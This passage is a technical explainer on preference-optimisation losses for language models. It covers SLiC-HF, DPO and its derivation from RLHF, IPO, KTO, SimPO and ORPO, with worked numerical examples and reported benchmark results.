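Much of the later work under the name SLiC uses a different loss. Liu and colleagues replaced each log-probability in the hinge with the log of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. With a margin of 1, every pair then starts with a loss of 1, and the loss for preferring A over B reaches zero when A is 1.09 times as likely as B, instead of 2.72 times. The 1.09 ratio happens to be the RLHF target for this pair, because the rewards differ by 1 and $\beta$ is 1. On summaries, the change raised the PaLM 2-L win rate from 60.5% to 66.6% for the direct form and from 67.3% to 68.5% for sample-rank.

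Hugging Face's "hinge" option implements this version. Its beta setting is the reciprocal of the margin, so a beta of 0.1 means a margin of 10. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the same formula as the SLiC-HF loss, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) also calls it SLiC. Results for "SLiC" may therefore come from a method that uses a reference model, unlike the original.

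In *RePO*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) kept the hinge free of a reference model, dropped the fine-tuning term and divided each log-probability by the response's length, so that responses no longer score lower just for being longer. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs ranked by a reward model and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares answers to open-ended requests. The length-corrected win rate was 24.0% before training, 33.9% with SLiC-HF and 57.7% with RePO. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports the same SLiC-HF figure but took it from a 2024 paper, so it is not a second test of the method.

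In the same experiments, with a margin of 0.4 per token, 48% of the pairs had passed the cut-off by step 200 and no longer affected the model. By step 400, 58% had passed it. Raising the margin kept more pairs active, which improved the win rate up to a point and then lowered it.

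## How does DPO turn preferences into a classification loss?

DPO trains the policy with the loss that RLHF uses to train its reward model. Like SLiC-HF, it is a contrastive method that learns from preference pairs. The developer chooses SLiC-HF's margin, whereas Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO's loss from the RLHF objective. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, DPO and RLHF therefore produce the same policy.

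### From the best policy to a loss

The derivation starts from the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty, which is the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The normaliser $Z(x)$ is impractical to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so all responses to a prompt share the same $\beta\log Z(x)$.

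The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so subtracting one reward from the other removes the shared term:

$$r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

The logistic function of this difference is the probability that a person prefers $y_c$. The right-hand side contains only probabilities of the two responses, which a language model can compute. DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and adjusts $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss is

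$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

This is the reward-model loss with $r_\phi(x,y)$ replaced by the implicit reward

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

A response has a positive implicit reward if the policy makes it more likely than the reference model does. Lambert notes that people often overlook this part of DPO. DPO fits a reward model whose best policy is the language model itself, although it looks like a way of training a policy without a reward model.

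Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that the task is ordinary binary classification. The input is a prompt with two responses, the label is the response people preferred, and the predicted probability is $\sigma$ of the difference in implicit reward. Standard results about logistic loss then apply. For example, if the average loss is within 0.005 of the lowest possible value, the classifier's accuracy is within 10 percentage points of the best possible.

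A prediction is correct when the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one is higher under the policy than under the reference model. The preferred response can still be the less probable of the two. Both can also lose probability, as long as the rejected one loses proportionally more.

The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses. Rafailov and colleagues derive a version of DPO for the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best response from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on. Every choice is among responses to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ drops out each time. Lambert says developers use this version far less than the pairwise one.

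### The gradient and its weight

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_r) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_c)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}\Big]$$

Each step makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. The factor $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_r) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_c))$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. The weight is 0.88 if the rejected response's implicit reward is two points higher than the chosen response's, and 0.12 if it is two points lower. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5.

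This weight never quite reaches zero, unlike the one in SLiC-HF's hinge, but the two losses are closely related. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that as $\beta$ grows very large, the DPO loss divided by $\beta$ approaches a hinge that reaches zero once the gap between the two log-probabilities is as wide as it was in the reference model.

With the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, a two-point lead in implicit reward means that the ratio of chosen to rejected probability has grown by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 500 million. If both responses are 100 tokens long, raising the probability of each chosen token by only about 10% and lowering that of each rejected token by about 10% is enough to produce this change.

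The reference model affects the gradient only through the weight, because its probabilities don't depend on $\theta$. Removing the weight therefore removes the reference model too, and nothing then limits how far training pushes the probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues tested this unweighted version as a baseline, raising the log-probability of chosen responses and lowering that of rejected ones. On TL;DR posts, the resulting model mostly repeated the word "when".

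### One training step

The pseudocode below shows a DPO step. `logp` is the log-probability of a whole response given the prompt, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

```
for each (prompt, chosen, rejected) in the batch:
    chosen_shift   = logp(policy, chosen)   - logp(reference, chosen)
    rejected_shift = logp(policy, rejected) - logp(reference, rejected)
    margin = beta * (chosen_shift - rejected_shift)
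    loss   = -log(sigmoid(margin))

average the losses over the batch
change the policy's parameters to lower the average
leave the reference model as it is
```

The step involves no text generation, separate reward model or value network. According to Lambert, storing the reference model's log-probabilities before training cuts peak memory in half.

Rafailov and colleagues used a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, with $\beta = 0.1$ for most tasks and 0.5 for summarization. Lambert recalls that DPO became popular only after developers had worked out which data suited it and discovered that it needed surprisingly low learning rates.

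In its original form, DPO is offline. Ideally, the reference model generates both responses in each pair, and people label them before training starts. In practice, developers often reuse published pairs generated by other models. If the model that generated the pairs is not available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the chosen responses and using the result as the reference model. This reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the data.

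### The example with three responses

Responses A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Under DPO, the loss on every pair starts at $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.693$, even though the reference model ranks B above both A and C. SLiC-HF's hinge loss starts at a different value for each pair because it compares raw probabilities.

Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and that people compare A and B many times. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they choose A 73% of the time and B 27%. Each label for A raises the ratio of A's probability to B's, and each label for B lowers it. As A's lead in implicit reward grows, labels for A get less weight and labels for B get more. Their effects balance when the lead is one point, because labels for A then have a share of 0.73 and a weight of 0.27, while labels for B have a share of 0.27 and a weight of 0.73. A's probability is then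 $0.4 \times e \approx 1.09$ times B's.

If the data cover all three pairs and the labels are unlimited, the same argument fixes the ratio of B to C at 4.53 and of A to C at 4.93. Only the RLHF target, with probabilities of 0.47 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.10 for C, has these ratios. The average loss at the target is still 0.58 for A against B and 0.37 for A against C, because no policy can predict noisy choices with certainty.

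Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, give the general rule. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer $y_c$ to $y_r$, the best policy for both DPO and RLHF satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

So $\beta$ controls how far a given majority can move the policy. The loss contains no explicit KL term, and only this exponent pulls the policy towards the reference model.

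| $\beta$ | A | B | C | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 2.96 |

With $\beta = 2$, the best policy still gives B more probability than A, although people prefer A. Yang and colleagues argue that such cases reveal a hidden condition in DPO's derivation, namely that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the RLHF optimum makes the preferred response more probable. That seems too strong, because the substitution into the Bradley-Terry model holds either way, and their own formula for the RLHF optimum can also leave the rejected response more probable. In the example, both methods have the same optimum, with 0.33 for A and 0.49 for B. The result is better read as a warning that, in both methods, a strong pull towards a poor reference model can preserve its mistakes.

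### What the equivalence theorem covers

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a quantity $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, because the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one response's reward from the other's and $f(x)$ cancels. They also give the same optimal policy, because $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ multiplies both the numerator and the normaliser and so cancels too.

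The DPO paper proves that if the reference model gives every response some probability, each group of equivalent rewards contains exactly one implicit reward, meaning one of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$. In the proof, subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt, from any reward in the group gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, by the formula at the start of the derivation.

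In the example, $\beta\log Z$ is 1.14, so rewards of 2, 1 and 0 become implicit rewards of 0.86, −0.14 and −1.14. The differences between rewards are unchanged, so DPO can write the reward in terms of a policy and still express any preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward model can.

Rafailov and colleagues use the same subtraction to explain some of PPO's instability. Leaving $\beta\log Z(x)$ in the reward doesn't change the best policy, but it can make PPO's gradient estimates much noisier. PPO needs a value network or some other baseline to remove the term, and a value network can be hard to train. DPO doesn't need a baseline because the subtraction in its loss cancels the term.

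The theorem describes which rewards a policy can represent, but it doesn't guarantee that training on a real dataset will find the right one. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) prove that DPO and RLHF reach equally good policies with infinite data if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the best policy. They point out that the original theory treats the reward model and the policy as tables with a separate adjustable entry for every response, whereas a language model has far fewer parameters than possible responses. If the language model can't represent the best policy, RLHF with an accurate reward model still finds the best one the model can represent, but DPO may reach a worse one.

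Limited coverage is a problem even when the policy is a table of probabilities. Suppose the data compare A with B thousands of times and never include C. DPO then fixes the ratio of A's probability to B's at 1.09 but leaves C's probability undetermined. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.05, 0.046 and 0.904 has the same loss as the RLHF target, even though it produces C, the worst response, about 90% of the time.

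Having few labels for each pair creates another gap. Chen and colleagues note that most preference datasets either use a single rater for each pair or publish only the majority verdict. A pair with one label looks unanimous, so $\alpha$ is 1 in the data and the ratio given by the formula goes to infinity. In the example, the 27% of labels that favoured B kept the ratio finite. Without them, nothing in the loss on that pair stops the policy from pushing B's probability towards zero.

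### Using the implicit reward as a score

A model trained with DPO can score responses without any extra network, since its implicit reward needs only the policy and the reference model. The score also splits into a contribution from every token:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The derivation treats the whole response as one action, so it gives no meaning to the terms for individual tokens. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) give these terms a meaning by deriving DPO again with each token as an action. Under this derivation, DPO can assign some credit to individual tokens, even though people labelled only whole responses. Searching for a likely continuation under a DPO policy is also equivalent to searching for a high-reward one. A simple beam search, which keeps several promising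 continuations at each token, improved noticeably on the basic DPO policy.

Implicit rewards can fall during training even when nothing has gone wrong. The average implicit reward over responses sampled from the reference model is $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, which starts at zero and is negative once the policy changes. In the example, it is −0.24 at the best policy. Fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses makes its samples resemble them, so the average implicit reward of the chosen responses tends to fall too. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues also attribute the decline to the choice of reference model.

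DPO's implicit reward seems to predict preferences less accurately than a separate reward model. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* compares the two on TL;DR, using the same settings and the same comparisons in the same order, and reports lower validation accuracy for DPO at three model sizes and with four random seeds. The two are equivalent in theory and were trained with the same kind of loss, but they were not equally accurate on new pairs. One suggested reason is that a difference of log-probabilities is harder to optimise than a single output score.

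### Film reviews with a known reward

Rafailov and colleagues ran their first experiment in 2023 on a task where they could measure the true reward. GPT-2 Large had to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier defined what counted as positive. After fine-tuning on reviews, the model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. The classifier then labelled all 150,000 pairs, six for each opening.

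The comparison covered 22 training runs with different methods and settings, including four values of $\beta$ for DPO and four KL targets for PPO. Every 100 steps, the researchers measured the policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference model. They measured both because a method can always gain some reward by moving further from the reference model. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence.

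DPO even did better than a PPO run that used the classifier's true score as its reward. Since that run had more information than DPO did, PPO must have optimised the shared objective less well, at least with these settings, even though the researchers had normalised its rewards and tuned it beyond an off-the-shelf version.

The task suited DPO. The starting model had written all the training responses, and each opening had six comparisons, so coverage was unusually good. The classifier also always chose the more positive continuation, so the labels had none of the noise of human preferences.

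### Summaries and news articles

The summarisation experiment used the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model and the TL;DR comparisons. DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned model. The researchers used GPT-4 to compare each method's summaries with the human-written ones at several sampling temperatures. At temperature 0 the model always picks its most probable next token, and higher temperatures make its choices more random.

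At temperature 0, which was best for PPO, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO won 57%. As the temperature rose, PPO's win rate could fall to the level of the original GPT-J, while DPO's was much steadier. DPO's highest win rate also exceeded that of best-of-n sampling. Further fine-tuning on the chosen summaries brought no significant improvement. Rafailov and colleagues had barely tuned $\beta$, so DPO might have done better with more tuning.

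A four-point gap depends a good deal on the judge. The researchers tried two prompts for GPT-4, one to judge which summary better covered the important points and another to consider concision as well. They also collected 272 human judgements comparing DPO summaries sampled at temperature 0.25 with PPO summaries sampled at temperature 0.

| Judge | Preferred DPO to PPO |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% |
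| GPT-4, prompt asking for concision | 54% |
| Human raters | 58% |

GPT-4 slightly favoured PPO with the simple prompt and DPO with the concision prompt. Rafailov and colleagues used the concision prompt for their main results because GPT-4's judgements with it matched people's better overall, and with the simple prompt GPT-4 favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. That choice is reasonable, but the two methods were so close that their ranking depended on the prompt.

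The human result is also limited because it comes from 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students in computer science and related fields. If every judgement were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 58% would run from about 52% to 64%. The real uncertainty is probably larger because two people judged each comparison. They agreed only 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Raters agreed 87% of the time when comparing PPO at temperature 1 with PPO at temperature 0, so they could tell summaries apart when the quality differed clearly.

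The researchers then had the same two models summarize news articles, which were not in either model's preference training data. GPT-4 again compared their summaries with reference summaries from the dataset.

| Temperature | DPO win rate | PPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

DPO and PPO both lost to the reference summaries most of the time, but DPO's lead over PPO was wider than on Reddit posts. PPO had also trained on extra Reddit prompts without preference labels, which DPO could not use. The result is early evidence that a policy trained on a fixed set of preference pairs does not cope worse with new kinds of text, though it comes from only two models and one judge.

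### Dialogue without a working PPO model

For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. They first fine-tuned it on the chosen replies to make a reference model. They then used GPT-4 to compare each method's replies with the chosen replies in the test set.

The DPO paper had no strong PPO model to compare against. It tested a public one that others had trained on this dataset, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B. As a rough stand-in for PPO, the paper sampled 128 replies per prompt from the fine-tuned model and used a reward model to pick the best. DPO did about as well or better with only one reply per prompt. Among the methods that didn't need heavy sampling, only DPO improved on the dataset's preferred replies.

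Matching best-of-128, a demanding baseline, is an achievement for a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on fixed data. But best-of-128 measures how well search over one model's samples works, so matching it doesn't show how DPO compares with well-tuned PPO on dialogue.

There was also no human evaluation here, and GPT-4, the judge, sometimes preferred the wrong reply. The DPO model, asked for 7 plus 2, answered nine and then added a rambling account of an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The dataset's chosen reply was "11", which GPT-4 preferred and called accurate. Because some chosen replies are wrong, beating them is sometimes a modest standard.

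DPO's dialogue win rate peaked fairly early in training and then declined slightly. Rafailov and colleagues asked whether this was over-optimisation, with the loss still improving while the replies got worse, but left the question for later work.

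## What does each method assume about the reward and the data?

The four methods need different kinds of feedback and train the model toward different policies. The last row of the table gives the policy each method would reach with unlimited data and a model that could represent any distribution over responses.

| | Quark | Chain of Hindsight | SLiC-HF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | A score for each response | A ranking or rating, turned into words | Which of two responses is better | Which of two responses is better |
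| Source of responses | The policy, throughout training | A fixed dataset, mostly from other models | A fixed dataset, or the fine-tuned model before training | A fixed dataset, ideally from the reference model |
| Learned judge | Usually, as the scoring function | None | None in the direct form, a ranking or reward model in sample-rank | None |
| Use of poor responses | Training text after a low reward token | Training text after "Bad" | Negative examples, up to a set margin | Negative examples, with a weight that shrinks |
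| Pull towards the starting model | KL penalty at every token | Loss on pretraining text | Fine-tuning term and the hinge's cut-off | Reference model inside the loss |
| Added to the prompt at use | Top reward token | "Good" | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ideal result | Top quantile of the pool, blended with the original model | Distribution of the chosen responses | A fixed ratio of chosen to rejected, however strong the preference | RLHF target, if the Bradley-Terry model holds |

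Quark and Chain of Hindsight take their target from the training responses, so it depends on which model wrote them. DPO's target is the same whichever model wrote the responses, as long as the comparisons link every response to the others, because the preference labels then determine the probability ratios between responses.

### Scores that cross prompts, and words the model understands

Quark sorts the responses to all prompts in one pool, so it needs scores that are comparable across prompts. A toxicity classifier provides such scores, but a Bradley-Terry reward model may not, because its scores have no fixed zero point and can all be higher for one prompt than for another.

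Suppose the responses to one prompt score 2, 1 and 0 and those to another score 12, 11 and 10. Quark would rank the worst response to the second prompt above the best response to the first. Its reward tokens would reflect the prompt rather than the quality of the answer. Subtracting each prompt's average score before sorting would remove the problem. The other three methods avoid it because they compare responses to the same prompt.

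Chain of Hindsight depends on the model's ability to use feedback in its context. If the words "Good" and "Bad" don't affect the model's output, the method reduces to ordinary fine-tuning on both good and bad responses. DPO and SLiC-HF can't fail this way because their gradients have opposite signs for good and bad responses, whether or not the model can use a label.

### One formula for the contrastive losses

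DPO and SLiC belong to one family of losses, as Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) show in *Generalized Preference Optimization*. So does identity preference optimisation (IPO), a later method that limits how far a pair of responses can move apart. All three have the form

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\big[f(\beta\rho_\theta)\big], \qquad \rho_\theta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

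where $\rho_\theta$ is the log-ratio margin, meaning how much training has raised the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The function $f$ is convex and slopes downwards at zero, so training begins by widening the margin.

- DPO uses the logistic loss, $f(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$.
- SLiC uses the hinge, $f(z) = \max(0, 1-z)$.
- IPO uses the squared loss, $f(z) = (z-1)^2$.

This SLiC is the later version with a reference model, not the original SLiC-HF.

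Tang and colleagues prove that the policy minimising any of these losses is also the best RLHF policy for a reward function that minimises the same $f$. Choosing a contrastive loss therefore means choosing how to fit a reward model. The choice matters most when raters disagree. If many raters compare the same two responses, $\beta\rho_\theta$ settles at the following values.

| Share preferring the better response | DPO | SLiC | IPO |
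|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 100% | No limit | 1 or more | 1 |

SLiC uses only the order of the two responses, so a 51% majority moves the policy as far as a 99% majority. DPO treats the frequency of the labels as a difference in reward. If a share $\alpha$ of the labels favors one response, the difference is $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, which grows quickly as $\alpha$ approaches 100%. Going from 98% to 99% agreement adds 0.70 to the difference, compared with 0.41 for going from 50% to 60%.

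DPO infers the difference in reward between two answers from how often raters prefer one to the other. This is correct if raters behave as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. But if two answers differ only by an obvious typo, raters might prefer the one without it 99% of the time, and DPO would treat that as a large gap in quality.

The Bradley-Terry model, which both DPO and RLHF use, also can't represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the two methods share an optimal policy even when the model is wrong, provided that the best-fitting rewards are finite, so a cycle is no reason to choose one over the other.

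The same $\beta$ has different effects in different losses. For small margins, any smooth $f$ behaves like a squared loss, with one term that rewards a wider margin and another that penalises its square. In this approximation, DPO matches the squared loss with half the $\beta$, so it needs a larger $\beta$ for equally strong regularisation. When Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models, the squared loss did best at a $\beta$ of about 1 and most others at about 10, but the best results were similar across losses.

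The pull also differs from RLHF's KL penalty in that it acts on responses in the dataset rather than on responses that the policy generates. In the same experiments, the two tended to rise together while the policy stayed near its starting point, but this correlation was much weaker when $\beta$ was small and the policy had moved far away.

### IPO's finite target

When every label favours the same response, DPO's loss has no minimum, because widening the margin $\rho_\theta$ always lowers it further. The loss is 0.31 at $\beta\rho_\theta = 1$, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. A larger $\beta$ makes the gradient fade at a smaller margin but does not create a minimum.

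If only one rater labels each comparison, every preference looks unanimous. Even with three raters, a response that 80% of people prefer wins all three votes about half the time.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO to keep the pull towards the reference model effective in this case. It maximises the chance that the policy's response beats one from a fixed source $\mu$, such as the model that wrote the dataset, minus a KL penalty with strength $\tau$:

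$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

IPO's best policy has the same form as RLHF's, with the win probability in place of the reward. A win probability can't exceed 1, whereas a Bradley-Terry reward difference can be infinite. IPO also doesn't assume that each response has a hidden score.

The loss follows from counting each pair twice, once in each order. With the winner first, the squared error pulls the margin towards $1/\tau$. With the loser first, it pulls the margin towards zero. The best compromise is halfway between them:

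$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\rho_\theta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2\Big]$$

This is the squared loss in the common formula with $\beta = 2\tau$. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes $1/\beta$ for $\tau$, so a larger $\beta$ there means a weaker pull toward the reference model.

In the simplest test, the reference model gives two responses equal probability and everyone prefers the same one. The table shows the probability of the preferred response under the best policy.

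| $\tau$ | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.99 |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained both losses on three responses with one label for each pair. After 18,000 steps, DPO put nearly all the probability on the top response at every $\tau$ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when $\tau$ was large. The policy in these experiments was a table of three probabilities, not a language model. In practice, developers stop training early, and Tang and colleagues note that DPO behaves reasonably well when preferences are not deterministic.

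Because win probabilities cover a narrow range, IPO needs a smaller coefficient than RLHF to move the policy equally far from the reference model. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and rewards of 2, 1 and 0. If the reference model also serves as $\mu$, IPO's best policy with $\tau = 1$ gives them probabilities of 0.25, 0.51 and 0.24. With $\tau = 0.2$, it gives 0.48, 0.43 and 0.09, close to the RLHF target for $\beta = 1$.

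*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that because IPO sets the same target margin for every pair, it pushes two nearly equal responses too far apart and doesn't push a pair with a large difference in quality far enough. This criticism applies when a pair has a single label, which doesn't show whether the choice was close. When a pair has many labels, disagreement between raters reduces the margin, as the earlier table shows.

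IPO's target also depends on which responses the policy's own are compared with. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) drew the comparison responses from the current policy instead of a fixed source. They proved that the solution is then a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy can improve on when the KL penalty applies to both. This solution makes sense even when preferences form a cycle.

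### Single labels in KTO

Pairs are harder to collect than ratings of single responses, such as a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for responses that each have one label, good or bad. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation. Its shape comes from prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. With equal weights for good and bad examples, the loss for a good response is

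$$1 - \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y) - \beta z_0\big)$$

where $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ is the same implicit reward as in DPO. For a bad response, the sign inside $\sigma$ is reversed. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. It does the job of the rejected response in a pair. If the policy raises a good response's probability only through some crude change that also moves it far from the reference model, $z_0$ rises too and cancels the gain.

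Measuring $z_0$ properly would require sampling from the policy. KTO instead uses a biased estimate that takes little compute. It pairs each prompt in a batch with the response to the next prompt, averages the log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero.

KTO doesn't need equal numbers of good and bad examples. When there are ten bad responses for every good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving each good response 10 to 15 times the weight of a bad one. With Llama-7B, KTO still outperformed DPO after they discarded up to 90% of the good examples.

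KTO's gradient is largest when a response's log-ratio equals $z_0$ and shrinks as the log-ratio moves away in either direction. When $\beta$ times the distance from $z_0$ is 5, the gradient is about 1/38 of its peak. DPO gives a badly misranked pair almost full weight, whereas KTO nearly ignores a response labeled good that the policy has made very unlikely. This helps if the label is wrong, but if the label is right and the example is just difficult, the model may never learn it.

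Training without pairs also loses information about the strength of a preference. If more than half of raters call a response good and $z_0$ is fixed, KTO's average loss keeps falling as the response becomes more likely. A 51% majority pushes the probability up more weakly than a 99% majority, but the loss has no minimum at a finite implicit reward in either case. When raters disagree about a pair, DPO's loss has its minimum at a finite reward gap between the two responses.

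### SimPO and ORPO without a reference model

DPO can rank a pair correctly by implicit reward and still leave the rejected response more probable. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that after DPO training the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO uses that average as the reward, which removes the need for a reference model:

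$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\Big)\Big]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. As in RePO, dividing by it stops responses from scoring lower just for being longer. Without the division, training produced longer and worse text.

The margin $\gamma$ sets how far the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, which are within the recommended ranges, the gap equals the margin when the chosen response's typical token is 1.65 times as probable as the rejected one's. Unlike SLiC-HF's hinge loss, the logistic loss keeps decreasing as the gap grows beyond that point.

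In SimPO, $\beta$ only scales the reward and no longer controls how closely the policy stays to the starting model, so the best policy is not the RLHF target. Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate and varied training data to limit drift from the starting model, and report that the KL divergence stayed low in their experiments.

*ORPO* (2024) removes the reference model and also merges preference training with supervised fine-tuning. Its loss fine-tunes on the chosen response and adds a contrastive term. As *RainbowPO* (2024) sets it out,

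$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log p_c + \lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} - \log\frac{p_r}{1-p_r}\Big)\Big]$$

where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the chosen and rejected responses' typical token probabilities, which correct for length as SimPO does, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the contrast.

The term compares odds because a ratio of probabilities would lower the rejected response's probability too much in a model that has not yet adapted to the task. Suppose $p_c$ is 0.73 and the loss requires a log gap of 2. Then $p_r$ has to fall to 0.27 if the term compares odds, and to 0.10 if it compares probabilities.

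### When the policy can't represent the reward

Shi and colleagues showed that DPO may end at a worse policy than RLHF when the model can't represent the best policy. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can even end at a worse policy than the one it started from, despite unlimited labels and perfect optimisation.

They treat a reward function as a point in a space with one dimension for every possible response to every prompt. Each setting of the model's parameters gives an implicit reward, and together these rewards form a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space. If the true reward lies on the surface, DPO finds it. Otherwise the statistical model is misspecified, meaning that it can't represent the true reward, and DPO picks the point on the surface that best predicts the labels, giving more weight to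 pairs of responses that appear more often in the data.

To illustrate the danger, suppose responses A, B and C still have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but the policy starts from equal probabilities and has a single parameter $t$. The probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to $e^t$, $e^{-t}$ and 1, so raising A's probability always lowers B's. The table gives the result with $\beta = 1$ when nearly all comparisons involve the same two responses.

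| Training | A | B | C | Average reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly B against C | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DPO, mostly A against B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| DPO, mostly A against C | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

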